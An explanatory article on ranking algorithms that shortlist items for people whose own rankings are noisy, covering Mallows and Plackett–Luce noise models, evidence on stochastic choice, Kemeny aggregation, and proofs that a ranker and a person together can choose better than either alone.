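# Aligning ranking algorithms with human utility when human rankings are noisy and item values differ

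## What does it mean to align a ranker with someone whose own ranking is noisy?

A ranking algorithm, or ranker, orders a large set of options and shows the first few to a person, who picks one. Route planners, film services and search engines work this way, and so does a chatbot that offers several answers to a question with more than one good answer. Because the person makes the final choice, a ranker's quality depends on how good that choice is.

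Researchers who study how to align such rankers ask which ordering serves the person best. Her own ranking is a less reliable answer than it seems, because people make errors when they rank things, even when the only standard is their own taste.

### Items, shortlist and choice

A ranker orders m items, with some error, and shows a person the first k as a shortlist. The person has her own ordering of the items, also with some error, and picks the shortlisted item she ranks highest. The ranker in effect decides alone when k = 1, and the person does when k = m. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, call a ranker in this role a curator.

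*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) gives two reasons for showing the person only k of the m items. Often m is too large for her to consider every item, as with news articles or possible routes between two towns. In other cases she could consider them all, but the algorithm's choice of k items gives her information she lacks. The paper's main example is a doctor choosing the right label for a medical record. The algorithm draws on a large amount of data and the doctor on conversations with the patient, and the algorithm can contribute only by showing its top k labels. Other arrangements are possible, such as a vote between the two rankings or several rounds of exchange, but many require the person to consider more than k items.

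The basic model also assumes that the order in which the shortlist appears on the screen has no effect on her. But real users often favour the item at the top, a tendency researchers call anchoring.

### Value, true ranking and realised ranking

A newcomer can easily run three things together.

The *value* of an item is a number representing how much it is worth to the person. Her *true ranking* orders the items from highest to lowest value, and we label them in that order, so x_1 is the best item for her, x_2 the second best, and so on down to x_m. Her *realised ranking* is the order she produces on one occasion, including any errors.

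Suppose three films, x_1, x_2 and x_3, are worth 10, 9 and 1 to one viewer and 10, 2 and 1 to another. Both viewers have the same true ranking, because a ranking leaves out how far apart the values are. Those differences still affect how much a mistake matters. If each viewer takes x_2 instead of x_1, the first loses 1 and the second loses 8. Now suppose a misleading trailer leads the first viewer to rank x_2 first. Her realised ranking changes, but her values and true ranking stay the same.

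Since both parties err, nobody can say in advance which item she will pick, and the natural measure of success is an average. Write v_j for the value of x_j. Her expected utility is the sum, over all items, of value times the probability of being picked:

expected utility = v_1 · P(she picks x_1) + v_2 · P(she picks x_2) + … + v_m · P(she picks x_m)

Each of these probabilities has two parts. For her to pick x_j, the shortlist must contain x_j, and she must place x_j above everything else on it. When her errors and the ranker's are independent, as the basic model assumes, this gives

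P(she picks x_j) = sum over all shortlists S containing x_j of P(the ranker shows S) · P(she puts x_j first among S)

A designer controls only the first factor. The second depends on the person, and the designer can influence it only by selecting sets from which that person tends to choose well.

Top-item recovery is the special case in which only x_1 has any value, so expected utility is proportional to the probability that she picks x_1. This suits the doctor, since only one label is right, but it suits choosing a film for the evening less well because the second-best film is usually still worth watching.

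### Aligned, misaligned and top-aligned

The ranker's output also varies around a fixed order, its *target ranking*, which it would produce every time if it made no errors. A ranker is *aligned* with a person if its target ranking equals her true ranking, and *misaligned* otherwise. A misaligned ranker is *top-aligned* if its target ranking still puts x_1 first.

Misalignment thus means having a different target ranking, rather than making larger errors. Song and colleagues treat the two as separately adjustable. A new training objective changes the target, while a change of temperature (the setting that controls how random a generative model's output is) changes the size of the errors. A ranker can therefore be aligned but very inaccurate, or misaligned but free of error. Telling the two apart requires several outputs, because a single order such as x_1, x_3, x_2 could be an aligned ranker's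 error or the order a misaligned ranker produces every time.

Some misalignment is unavoidable when one ranker serves several people. If Alice prefers horror films and Bob prefers comedies, a single target ranking can match at most one of their preferences.

### The route example

Song and colleagues illustrate their main idea with a driver, Alice, and three routes. Her true ranking is x_1, x_2, x_3, and only the best route has any value to her. She ranks the routes correctly nine times out of ten and swaps the first two the other time. She therefore takes x_1 90% of the time when she chooses alone from all three.

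Now a route planner that has the target ranking x_1, x_3, x_2 and makes no errors shows her only the first two routes, x_1 and x_3. She no longer sees x_2, which she sometimes mistakes for the best route, so she picks x_1 every time.

An equally error-free ranker with her own true ranking as its target would show her x_1 and x_2. That removes only x_3, which she never picked anyway, and leaves her with the one comparison she gets wrong. The same arithmetic covers other targets:

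| Target ranking | Relation to Alice | Shortlist | She picks x_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (she chooses alone) | – | x_1, x_2, x_3 | 90% |
| x_1, x_2, x_3 | aligned | x_1, x_2 | 90% |
| x_1, x_3, x_2 | misaligned, top-aligned | x_1, x_3 | 100% |
| x_2, x_1, x_3 | misaligned | x_1, x_2 | 90% |
| x_2, x_3, x_1 | misaligned | x_2, x_3 | 0% |

The fourth row gives the same result as the aligned ranker because Alice sees the shortlist as a set, so its order makes no difference to her. Most ways of being misaligned benefit no one, as the last row illustrates.

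The example is deliberately simple. An error-free ranker that puts x_1 first could show x_1 alone, and Alice would be equally well off. The comparison therefore matters only when k has to be greater than 1, because the ranker makes errors too, serves people with different favourites, or, as with the doctor, cannot impose a single answer. The size of the gain also depends on x_2 being worthless. If x_2 were worth 80% as much as x_1, Alice alone would get 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.98 of the best possible value, and the misaligned ranker would add 0.02 instead of 0.1. Finally, the designer needs to know which route Alice confuses with the best one.

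### Why people are noisy about their own preferences

It is easy to justify treating the doctor's ranking as noisy, because there is a fact about which label is right and she can be wrong about it. Alice's case is similar, since she may not know about the traffic. Noise is harder to justify with films or dishes, because the standard is the person's own preference and it is not obvious how they could be wrong about that.

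The main evidence that human rankings are noisy is that people give different answers when offered the same choice several times, which experimenters have observed since the 1950s. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva asked 80 students ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries. They paid each student for one randomly drawn round, which removed the incentive to hedge across rounds. When the repetitions of a question were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer at least once. When the same question came three times in a row, and the students knew that it would, 71% still did.

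Nearly all the switching occurred on questions with no obvious winner. On one such question, the first lottery paid 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens and the second paid 19, 32, 38 or 86, with each lottery's four amounts equally likely and 20 tokens worth a dollar. About half the students switched on it. Almost nobody switched when one lottery was clearly better. Subjects also switched on choices that didn't involve gambling. In short follow-up experiments, 34% switched on a choice between sums of money at different dates, and 42% on a choice about how to divide money among participants.

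What the switching means is less settled, and it matters for the model. Agranov and Ortoleva distinguish three explanations:

- Preferences themselves may change from moment to moment. Then there is no fixed true ranking for a ranker to match.
- Preferences may be stable while people make mistakes in acting on them. This is what the model of a noisy person assumes.
- People may vary their answers on purpose, for instance to hedge. Then a shortlist that stops them from varying takes away something they wanted.

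The two authors favour the third explanation for most of their data, mainly because students switched answers even when a question was repeated immediately, and neither a change of mood nor a new mistake seems likely in that time. Of the students who switched on these immediate repeats, 79% said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, and 29% of all students paid at least once to let a coin decide.

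Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, dispute this reading. They point out that the hard questions in the original experiment paired lotteries of nearly equal utility and the easy ones paired lotteries far apart in utility, with nothing in between, so the labels "hard" and "easy" absorbed the effect of closeness. In a new experiment, they estimated each participant's utilities from 20 lottery pairs and tested the estimates on 37 others, most of which fell in that gap. People were less consistent the closer they were to indifference, as we would expect if the inconsistency came from errors of judgement. Some participants did randomise deliberately, but this was infrequent in their data when it cost money. Participants chose a coin flip they had to pay for 4.5% of the time, and 165 out of 221 never chose one.

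The dispute is still open. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the original design with 109 students and a different set of lotteries. Excluding pairs in which one lottery dominated the other, choices varied in 34 to 38% of cases when repetitions were spaced and in 20 to 27% when they were consecutive. They interpret the variation that remained with consecutive repetitions as largely deliberate, and the drop as a sign that some of the rest is inattention. In their survey of the field, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) acknowledge that preferences vary and that people make mistakes, and present deliberate randomising as an additional cause. It seems that error accounts for a real share of inconsistent choice, and that nobody has yet established how large that share is.

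Song and colleagues cite Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment to support the claim that people choose noisily among films and dishes on a menu, but its subjects chose mainly among lotteries. People also rank inconsistently outside the laboratory. German university applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at once, only one of which would count, and 14% submitted rankings that disagreed with each other, though they had no strategic reason to. The survey counts this inconsistency as deliberate. Song and colleagues know of no dataset on preferences over ordinary goods that cleanly separates differences between people from noise within one person.

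They also say that the assumption of noisy rankings is weak for political opinions. People usually know their own political opinions and can report them faithfully, and much of the work on fitting one AI system to users with conflicting views rightly assumes this. The noisy model fits lower-stakes matters better, such as recommendations, routine emails or code. The distinction matters because a shortlist can't help someone who can look through every item and always recognises x_1, and it harms them if it leaves x_1 out.

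### From aligned rankers to misaligned ones

Donahue and colleagues posted a paper on this question in 2023 and presented it at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2024. In their model, the person and the ranker share the same correct order and differ only in their errors, so every ranker they consider is aligned in the sense used above. The goal is to pick x_1. They asked which k gives the best chance of doing so, and whether the person and the ranker together can do better than either alone. One extension they left for later was a ranker whose target does not put the best item first.

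Kate Donahue then studied misalignment with three new co-authors in Song and colleagues' paper. They presented a preliminary version at the EAAMO conference in 2025 and posted the full paper that November. They let the target ranking differ from the true ranking in any way and let items other than the best one have value. They also consider a population of people who share one ranker. Their first problem is to find which target ranking, with how much error around it, gives one person the highest expected utility when her values and errors are fixed. The route example proves that the best target is not always her own true ranking. How often another target is better, and how much she gains from it, depends on the kinds of error that she and the ranker make.

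## How are noisy rankings modelled?

To calculate how well a person does with a given ranker, a designer needs the probability of every order that either might produce. A noise model supplies these probabilities, which are higher for orders closer to a central ranking. The central ranking is the true ranking for the person and the target ranking for the ranker. Song and colleagues use two standard models. In the Mallows model, the chance of confusing two items depends on how many places apart they are, while in random utility models it depends on the difference in their values.

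### The Mallows model

The *Kendall tau distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs of items that they put in opposite orders. If the true ranking is x_1, x_2, x_3, then the ranking x_2, x_3, x_1 is at distance 2 from it, because it puts both x_2 and x_3 above x_1 but correctly keeps x_2 above x_3. A complete reversal of m items gets all m(m − 1)/2 pairs wrong.

In the model that Colin Mallows proposed in 1957, a ranking π at distance d from the centre has probability

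P(π) = exp(−φ·d) / Z = q^d / Z

Here φ is the accuracy, q = exp(−φ), and Z is the sum of q^d over all rankings, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional wrong pair multiplies the probability by q. Three items have six possible rankings:

| Ranking | Wrong pairs | Weight | Probability at φ = 1 (q = 0.368) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1, x_2, x_3 | 0 | 1 | 48.6% |
| x_1, x_3, x_2 | 1 | q | 17.9% |
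| x_2, x_1, x_3 | 1 | q | 17.9% |
| x_2, x_3, x_1 | 2 | q² | 6.6% |
| x_3, x_1, x_2 | 2 | q² | 6.6% |
| x_3, x_2, x_1 | 3 | q³ | 2.4% |

The weights add up to Z = (1 + q)(1 + q + q²). At φ = 0 all six rankings are equally likely, and at φ = 3 the correct one has probability 90.5%.

The two factors of Z correspond to two choices made when building the ranking from the top down. The first choice fills first place, with weight 1 for the best item, q for the second-best and q² for the third-best. The second choice fills second place from the two remaining items, with weight 1 for the better one and q for the other. Choosing an item ahead of r better remaining items creates exactly r wrong pairs, so its weight is q^r. For example, the ranking x_2, x_1, x_3 requires choosing x_2 first, with probability q/(1 + q + q²), and then x_1 over x_3, with probability 1/(1 + q). The product is q/Z, as in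 the table. *Choosing to Rank* (Ragain and Ugander, 2019) calls this procedure repeated selection.

The Marquis de Condorcet described an equivalent procedure in the 18th century (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015, *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*). A voter compares every pair of items separately and gets each comparison right with the same probability p. If the results form a cycle, such as x_1 over x_2, x_2 over x_3 and x_3 over x_1, the voter discards them all and starts again. This is the Mallows model with q = (1 − p)/p, so φ = 1 corresponds to p = 73.1%. With three items at that accuracy, about one attempt in five ends in a cycle. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, call the model "somewhat unrealistic" and say it is widely used partly because it is convenient to control all the noise with one parameter.

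### Closed forms

The Mallows model is also popular because many of its probabilities have short formulas. Z_n denotes the sum 1 + q + … + q^(n−1).

The probability that x_i comes first is the first step of repeated selection:

P(x_i comes first) = q^(i−1) / Z_m

With three items and φ = 1, the probability of being ranked first is 66.5% for x_1, 24.5% for x_2 and 9.0% for x_3. The probability that x_1 is ranked in place i is also q^(i−1)/Z_m, so an aligned ranker includes x_1 in a shortlist of k items with probability Z_k/Z_m. For a shortlist of two of the three items at φ_a = 1, this probability is 91.0%.

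Song and colleagues derive the probability that a particular set S of k items fills the first k places, in any order:

P(S comes first) = q^(sum of positions in S − k(k+1)/2) · (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_k) / (Z_m · Z_(m−1) · … · Z_(m−k+1))

The position of an item here is its place in the central ranking. For given m, k and q, only the sum of the positions matters. Take an aligned ranker that shows two items out of four at φ_a = 1:

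| Shortlist | Sum of positions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| x_1, x_2 | 3 | 58.6% |
| x_1, x_3 | 4 | 21.6% |
| x_1, x_4 | 5 | 7.9% |
| x_2, x_3 | 5 | 7.9% |
| x_2, x_4 | 6 | 2.9% |
| x_3, x_4 | 7 | 1.1% |

The shortlists {x_1, x_4} and {x_2, x_3} are equally likely, although only the first contains the best item. For a misaligned ranker, the same probabilities apply to positions in its target ranking. If the target is x_1, x_4, x_3, x_2, the shortlist {x_1, x_4} has a probability of 58.6%.

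For the person, the most useful formula gives the probability that she puts x_i above a worse item x_j. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, give an expression that depends only on the distance between the two items in her true ranking, g = j − i:

P(x_i above x_j) = (g + 1)/(1 − q^(g+1)) − g/(1 − q^g)

For neighbours, the probability of a correct order simplifies to 1/(1 + q). At φ = 1, a person correctly orders neighbours 73.1% of the time, items two places apart 84.4% of the time and items three places apart 91.7% of the time. These probabilities don't depend on the number of other items or on whether the pair is near the top or bottom of the ranking.

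Condorcet's voter makes every comparison with the same accuracy, but her rankings are more reliable for distant pairs because she discards attempts that contain a cycle. Among three items with true order x_1, x_2, x_3, a cycle in which x_3 beats x_1 needs only one wrong comparison, while a cycle in which x_1 beats x_3 needs two. Discarding cycles therefore removes a larger share of the attempts where she got x_1 and x_3 wrong than of those where she got them right.

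When k = 2, the pair formula fully describes the person's choice from the shortlist. For longer shortlists, Song and colleagues prove that she picks the best item with probability at least 1/Z_k. The probability is exactly 1/Z_k when the shortlisted items are consecutive in her true ranking, and gaps between them raise it.

These results assume that the person orders the shortlist using a ranking of all m items, including those she never sees. If she instead formed a Mallows ranking of only the two items shown to her, x_1 and x_3 would become neighbours. She would then choose correctly 73.1% of the time whether the alternative to x_1 was x_2 or x_3, and a ranker could not help her by replacing x_2 with x_3. The usual assumption is more plausible when items differ in real features that she perceives imperfectly, since hiding x_2 does not make x_3 look any better.

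### Random utility and Plackett–Luce

In a random utility model, the person perceives each item's value with an independent random error and sorts the items by perceived value. Donahue and colleagues use normally distributed errors. There is generally no simple formula for the probability of a whole ranking under these errors, so they study this case numerically.

Errors from a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, do give a simple formula. The result is the Plackett–Luce model. It too fills the ranking from the top by repeated selection, and at each step the probability of choosing an item is

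exp(v_j/s) / (sum of exp(v/s) over the items not yet placed)

where v_j is the item's value and s is the noise scale. With only two items to compare, this becomes

P(x_i above x_j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/s)), where gap = v_i − v_j

The two film viewers from earlier show how this differs from Mallows. One values the three films at 10, 9 and 1, the other values them at 10, 2 and 1, and s = 2 for both.

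| Event | Mallows, φ = 1, either viewer | Plackett–Luce, values 10, 9, 1 | Plackett–Luce, values 10, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 above x_2 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 98.2% |
| x_2 above x_3 | 73.1% | 98.2% | 62.2% |
| x_1 above x_3 | 84.4% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| x_1 first of all three | 66.5% | 61.8% | 97.1% |

In the Mallows model, both viewers make the same errors, even though the second viewer loses far more utility than the first by choosing x_2 over x_1. In the Plackett–Luce model, she rarely makes that mistake because she values x_1 much more than x_2. Her errors are mostly between x_2 and x_3, where she loses little utility.

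The Mallows and Plackett–Luce models differ even when the values are evenly spaced. If each item is worth s more than the next, the Plackett–Luce weights for first place are in the proportions 1, q, q² with q = 0.368, as in the Mallows model at φ = 1. If x_2 takes first place, x_1 and x_3 become neighbours in the Mallows model and have weights 1 and q for second place, whereas in the Plackett–Luce model they keep their values and have weights 1 and q². As a result, x_1 finishes above x_3 88.1% of the time overall in the Plackett–Luce model, compared with 84.4% in the Mallows model.

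The evidence on inconsistent choice favours random utility on this point. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that people are less consistent the closer they are to indifference, which the Mallows model cannot represent. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, also advise caution about their own Mallows results, since a model that ignores values can produce arbitrarily large losses. However, the Mallows model is much easier to analyse. They prove their theorem for it with any number of candidates, but for random utility with normal or Laplace errors (Laplace has heavier tails), they prove it only for three.

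The choice of model can reverse a conclusion. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider a hiring committee that has hired the top candidate in its ranking and wants to hire a second. It can take the next name on its list or meet again and produce a new ranking of equal accuracy. In the Mallows model, the new ranking always gives a better second hire on average. In the Plackett–Luce model, it makes no difference, because each remaining candidate has the same chance of being hired either way. With Laplace errors and 15 candidates, the new ranking can be worse. Results about shortlists may also depend on the model, so they deserve suspicion until someone has checked them in more than one.

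Neither model fits real rankings especially well. Ragain and Ugander compared both with richer models on data from sushi preferences, elections, car races and search results. In the richer models, an item's appeal can depend on what else is available. These models predicted unseen rankings better. They improved on Plackett–Luce mainly in the places below first, and predicted the top item about as well as it did.

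The original papers use the same symbols for different quantities. Song and colleagues use β for the noise scale when they define the Plackett–Luce model, but in their simulations they use it for the rate at which values decrease down the true ranking. A larger noise scale means more errors, while a larger decay rate means more unequal values. Below, s is always the noise scale and β is always the value decay rate. Boehmer and colleagues use φ for q, so their φ = 0 means no errors, while Kleinberg and Raghavan use φ for 1/q.

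### Two general properties

Some of the theorems on misaligned rankers hold for any noise model with two properties. Song and colleagues state that both Mallows and Plackett–Luce have these properties.

The first is *inversion-monotonicity*. If a ranking correctly places x_i above x_j, exchanging only these two items must produce a less likely ranking. For example, exchanging x_1 and x_4 in x_2, x_1, x_3, x_4 gives x_2, x_4, x_3, x_1. The number of wrong pairs rises from one to four, and the Mallows weight falls from q to q⁴.

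Some patterns of error are not inversion-monotonic. For example, a driver might confuse her best and worst routes because their names are similar, so that she produces the correct ranking x_1, x_2, x_3 90% of the time and x_3, x_2, x_1 the other 10%. Swapping x_1 and x_2 in her wrong ranking gives x_3, x_1, x_2, which has fewer errors, but she never produces it. Theorems that rely on inversion-monotonicity therefore do not apply to her rankings.

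Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*, prove the property for Mallows and for random utility with Gumbel or normal errors. Their definition is slightly weaker because it requires only that the new ranking be no more likely than the old one. When two items have equal value, exchanging them in a Plackett–Luce ranking leaves its probability unchanged, which satisfies the weaker definition but not the strict one.

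The second property is *label-invariance*, which means that errors depend on the items' places or values and not on their identities. If a driver swaps her best two routes 10% of the time, label-invariance requires that she would do so whichever roads they were. The property fails if she systematically overrates motorways. Theorists need label-invariance to compare rankers. If two rankers differ only in that x_2 and x_3 trade places in their targets, then the second ranker's probabilities are the first's with the two names exchanged, and any difference in the person's utility must come from the target.

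### The same φ with more items

An accuracy of φ = 1 does not describe the same quality of ranking for three items as for a hundred. Boehmer and colleagues give a formula for the expected number of wrong pairs, and at φ = 1 it leads to the following figures:

| Items | Expected wrong pairs | Share of all pairs | x_1 comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 23.1% | 66.5% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 10.3% | 63.2% |
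| 100 | 57 | 1.2% | 63.2% |

The number of errors grows roughly linearly with the number of items, while the number of pairs grows quadratically. Each new item in effect joins the bottom of the true ranking, where it is easy to tell apart from the good items, so the probability that x_1 comes first barely changes.

A normalised version of the model instead holds the share of wrong pairs fixed. Keeping it at 23.1% for ten items requires φ to fall to about 0.47, and x_1 then comes first only 38% of the time. This version spreads new items through the whole ranking, so some of them are close rivals to x_1.

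Boehmer and colleagues tested which version matches real data using Spotify's daily charts, college football rankings and stages of the Tour de France. In all three, the level of disagreement stayed about the same however many items there were, as in the normalised version. The estimated q was about 0.6 for Spotify months with 50 to 60 songs and about 0.8 for 160 songs. The accuracy parameter φ therefore falls from 0.51 to 0.22, although nothing suggests that the longer charts come from a noisier process. For shortlists, a result computed for four items at φ = 0.5 is thus weak evidence about forty items at the same φ. They accept that the ordinary version may suit lists of recommended products, where each further item is probably worse than those already listed.

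### Estimating the centre and the accuracy

If several observed rankings come independently from one Mallows model, their joint probability is q raised to the total number of disagreements with the centre, divided by a constant that is the same for every centre. The most likely centre is therefore the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the observed ones, whatever the value of q. Social choice theorists call this the Kemeny ranking.

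Once the centre is known, φ is easy to find. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (2025) shows that the best estimate is the unique value at which the model's expected number of wrong pairs equals the average number observed. Suppose a person ranks three items on five occasions and produces x_1, x_2, x_3 twice and x_1, x_3, x_2; x_2, x_1, x_3; and x_2, x_3, x_1 once each. The ranking x_1, x_2, x_3 has a total distance of 4 from these five, and every other ranking has at least 5, so it is the centre. The average distance is 0.8, which gives φ ≈ 0.84.

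When there are only a few items, a computer can try every possible centre. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) does this for 15,000 rankings of five language models, checking all 120 orders and then fitting φ. Resampling the data 1,000 times gave the same centre every time. But ten items have 3.6 million orders and twenty have more than 10^18, and no known method finds the Kemeny ranking quickly in every case. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

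Kemeny aggregation is NP-hard even with only three rankings. Madarasi proved this previously open case in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026), and Peters proved it independently in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026), using a construction that the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found. Elkind and Shah report that identifying only the best item, the one most likely to be x_1, is also NP-hard.

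These are worst-case results, and the problem is much easier when the rankings agree. Madarasi notes that if more than two thirds of the rankings agree on the order of every pair, the majority orderings are consistent and together form the Kemeny ranking. Rankings from a Mallows model reach that level of agreement only if φ is above about 0.69, because the share that puts neighbours in the right order tends to 1/(1 + q). But bare majorities are enough if they are consistent, and with enough rankings from a Mallows model they almost certainly are. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, for any method that follows consistent pairwise majorities, the number of rankings needed to recover the centre with high probability grows only logarithmically with the number of items.

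The Plackett–Luce model avoids the search over centres, because each ranking breaks up into a series of choices that standard methods can handle. But its rankings depend only on the ratio of values to noise, so a person with values 10, 9 and 1 and s = 2 behaves exactly like one with values 5, 4.5 and 0.5 and s = 1. Mallows rankings contain no information about values. Under either model, a designer who wants to know how much utility a person loses from a mistake needs information beyond the rankings.

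### Personal noise or different tastes?

The estimates above assume repeated rankings from one source. Most datasets instead contain one ranking from each of many people, which creates a problem that collecting rankings from more people cannot solve.

Suppose a thousand people each rank three films once, and the six possible orders appear in exactly the proportions of the first table, from 48.6% down to 2.4%. Everyone may have the same true ranking and report it with errors at φ = 1. Or it may be that nobody makes errors, and 48.6% of people truly prefer the first order, 17.9% the second, and so on. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but a good shortlist could help everyone if the first is correct, while no shortlist can improve on letting people choose for themselves if the second is.

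Researchers have to assume whether variation in rankings reflects taste or error. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) simulates users with a mixture of several Mallows models, each with its own centre, and treats all the resulting variation as differences in taste. Song and colleagues use the same formula to model one person's errors, but with their real data on sushi, they treat each recorded ranking as exact and add simulated errors to it.

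Even within a group of people with similar rankings, the remaining variation could be either noise or finer differences in taste. The groups may also be misleading. *MoPLEx* (2026), which fits mixtures of Plackett–Luce models for use in AI alignment, warns that its method might learn spurious links between preferences and particular demographics.

Asking the same people again separates the two explanations. If everyone shares one true ranking and errs independently at φ = 1, a person's second ranking of the three films will match her first only 31% of the time. If nobody errs and tastes are stable, it will match every time. However, people could remember their first rankings, which would inflate the match rate. People who vary their answers on purpose would also look like people who make mistakes, a difficulty that Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment raised.

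## Why can two noisy rankings choose better than one?

Suppose a person and an aligned ranker are equally accurate, so each puts x_1 first equally often. If their errors are independent, the person can still choose better by letting the ranker shorten the list first. Donahue and colleagues prove that when both rankings come from Mallows models with the same φ, and the ranker shows her two out of three or more items, she picks x_1 more often than either would alone. Researchers call it *complementarity* when the two together do better than either alone.

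### Three items at φ = 1

Take three items of which only x_1 has value, a shortlist of two, and φ = 1 for both parties. Either party alone chooses x_1 66.5% of the time. Together they choose it 69.3% of the time:

| Shortlist | Ranker shows it | She picks x_1 from it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1, x_2 | 66.5% | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| x_1, x_3 | 24.5% | 84.4% | 20.7% |
| x_2, x_3 | 9.0% | 0% | 0% |

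We can find the source of the extra 2.8 points by breaking up her solo choice in the same way. When she ranks all three items herself, her top two form a shortlist. She is as accurate as the ranker, so each pair of items makes up her shortlist exactly as often as it makes up the ranker's. The two procedures can therefore differ only in how reliably she puts x_1 above the other item in the pair.

She ranks x_1 above x_2 73.1% of the time, whether they are her own top two or the ranker has removed x_3. The two cases differ for x_1 and x_3. If these are her own top two, she has wrongly placed x_2 last. Only two rankings do that: x_1, x_3, x_2, which has one wrong pair, and x_3, x_1, x_2, which has two. The first is 1/q times as likely as the second, so she puts x_1 above x_3 73.1% of the time. If the ranker has removed x_2 instead, her own ranking can be any of the six, and she puts x_1 above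 x_3 84.4% of the time.

A ranking with x_2 in last place contains an error that favours x_3, and it is less likely to order x_1 and x_3 correctly than a fresh ranking is. The difference in accuracy is 11.3 points, and the shortlist {x_1, x_3} comes up 24.5% of the time, so the whole gain is 11.3 × 0.245 ≈ 2.8 points.

The calculation also shows why independence matters. If her ranking always matched the ranker's, she would pick the ranker's first item and be right 66.5% of the time. Anchoring moves her towards that case by making her ranking more like the ranker's.

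With three items, the gain has a short formula:

gain = q²(1 − q) / ((1 + q)(1 + q + q²)²)

The improvement is zero when both parties guess at random (q = 1) and when both are perfect (q = 0). It peaks at 2.8 points near φ = 0.86 and falls to 0.2 points by φ = 3. The improvement can be larger when there are more items. With ten items at φ = 1, a shortlist of two raises her chance of picking x_1 from 63.2% to 67.9%.

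### Good events and bad events

In their proof, Donahue and colleagues compare the pair with the ranker acting alone. A *good event* is a combination of the two realised rankings in which the person picks x_1 although the ranker put another item first. A *bad event* is one in which the ranker put x_1 first but the person picks another item. Complementarity holds if good events are more likely in total than bad ones.

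The proof matches each good event with exactly one bad event. If the ranker puts x_j first in a good event, swapping x_1 and x_j in both rankings produces a bad event, and repeating the swap restores the good event. With three items and a shortlist of two, there are six such matches. In the table, 312 stands for the ranking x_3, x_1, x_2, and wrong pairs are counted across both rankings.

| Good event (ranker, person) | Wrong pairs | Matching bad event (ranker, person) | Wrong pairs |
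|---|---|---|---|
| 213, 123 | 1 | 123, 213 | 1 |
| 213, 132 | 2 | 123, 231 | 2 |
| 213, 312 | 3 | 123, 321 | 3 |
| 312, 132 | 3 | 132, 312 | 3 |
| 312, 213 | 3 | 132, 231 | 3 |
| 312, 123 | 2 | 132, 321 | 4 |

When both parties have the same φ, each wrong pair multiplies the probability by q, whoever makes the error, so the first five good events are as likely as their partners. In the last row, the ranker puts the worst item first and the person ranks everything correctly. At φ = 1, this happens 3.2% of the time and its partner happens 0.4% of the time, which accounts for the full 2.8 points.

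The same counting works for any number of items. In a good event with a shortlist of two, the ranker puts x_1 second, directly below x_j. Swapping the two items removes exactly one wrong pair from the ranker's ranking. The person picked x_1, so she ranks it above x_j, and the swap adds at least one wrong pair to her ranking. The total number of wrong pairs never falls, so a bad event is never more likely than the good event it is matched with. The total can also rise. For example, if the ranker puts the worst of m items first and x_1 second, and the person puts x_1 first and the worst item last, the swap removes one wrong pair from the ranker's ranking and adds 2m − 3 to hers.

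The matching does not depend on the noise model, on k or even on independence. There are always as many good events as bad ones, so any gain must come from some rankings being more likely than others. The proof uses the Mallows model only to show that a bad event is never more likely than the good event matched with it. Donahue and colleagues also simulated a random utility model with normal errors, using ten items and a shortlist of two. When both parties had the same level of noise, the pair did better than either party alone at every level tested.

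### Longer shortlists and several valuable items

The matching argument fails for longer shortlists. Suppose the ranker shows three of four items. It ranks all four x_3, x_2, x_1, x_4, and the person ranks them x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4. This is a good event with four wrong pairs in total. Exchanging x_1 and x_3 in both rankings gives a bad event with only two wrong pairs, which is more likely. The ranker and the person together might still do better overall, but matching events one by one no longer proves it.

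Song and colleagues prove the result for every k from 2 to m − 1, and for any number of valuable items, by generalising the comparison between a private shortlist and a fresh look. Their argument has three steps:

1. With equal accuracy and the same central ranking, the person's own top k items are a given set S exactly as often as the ranker's shortlist is S.
2. If S is her own top k, her order within S follows a Mallows model in which the items of S are neighbours, whatever their real distances. She then puts one of the best s items of S first with probability Z_s/Z_k, where Z_n is again 1 + q + … + q^(n−1).
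3. If the ranker supplies S instead, the gaps between its items count in her favour. The same probability is at least Z_s/Z_k, and for some sets it is higher.

Here is what happens with four items, k = 3 and φ = 1:

| Set of three | Probability | x_1 first, if the set is her own top three | x_1 first, if the ranker supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1, x_2, x_3 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| x_1, x_2, x_4 | 23.7% | 66.5% | 70.2% |
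| x_1, x_3, x_4 | 8.7% | 66.5% | 80.1% |
| x_2, x_3, x_4 | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |

Overall, she picks x_1 64.4% of the time alone and 66.4% of the time with the ranker. A shortlist of two would raise this to 68.3%.

The third step also implies that, for every i, the ranker makes her at least as likely to end up with one of her best i items. Her expected utility therefore cannot fall, whatever the items are worth to her, and it rises unless they are all worth the same. An aligned ranker of equal accuracy would choose exactly as well alone as she would, so the pair also does better than the ranker alone.

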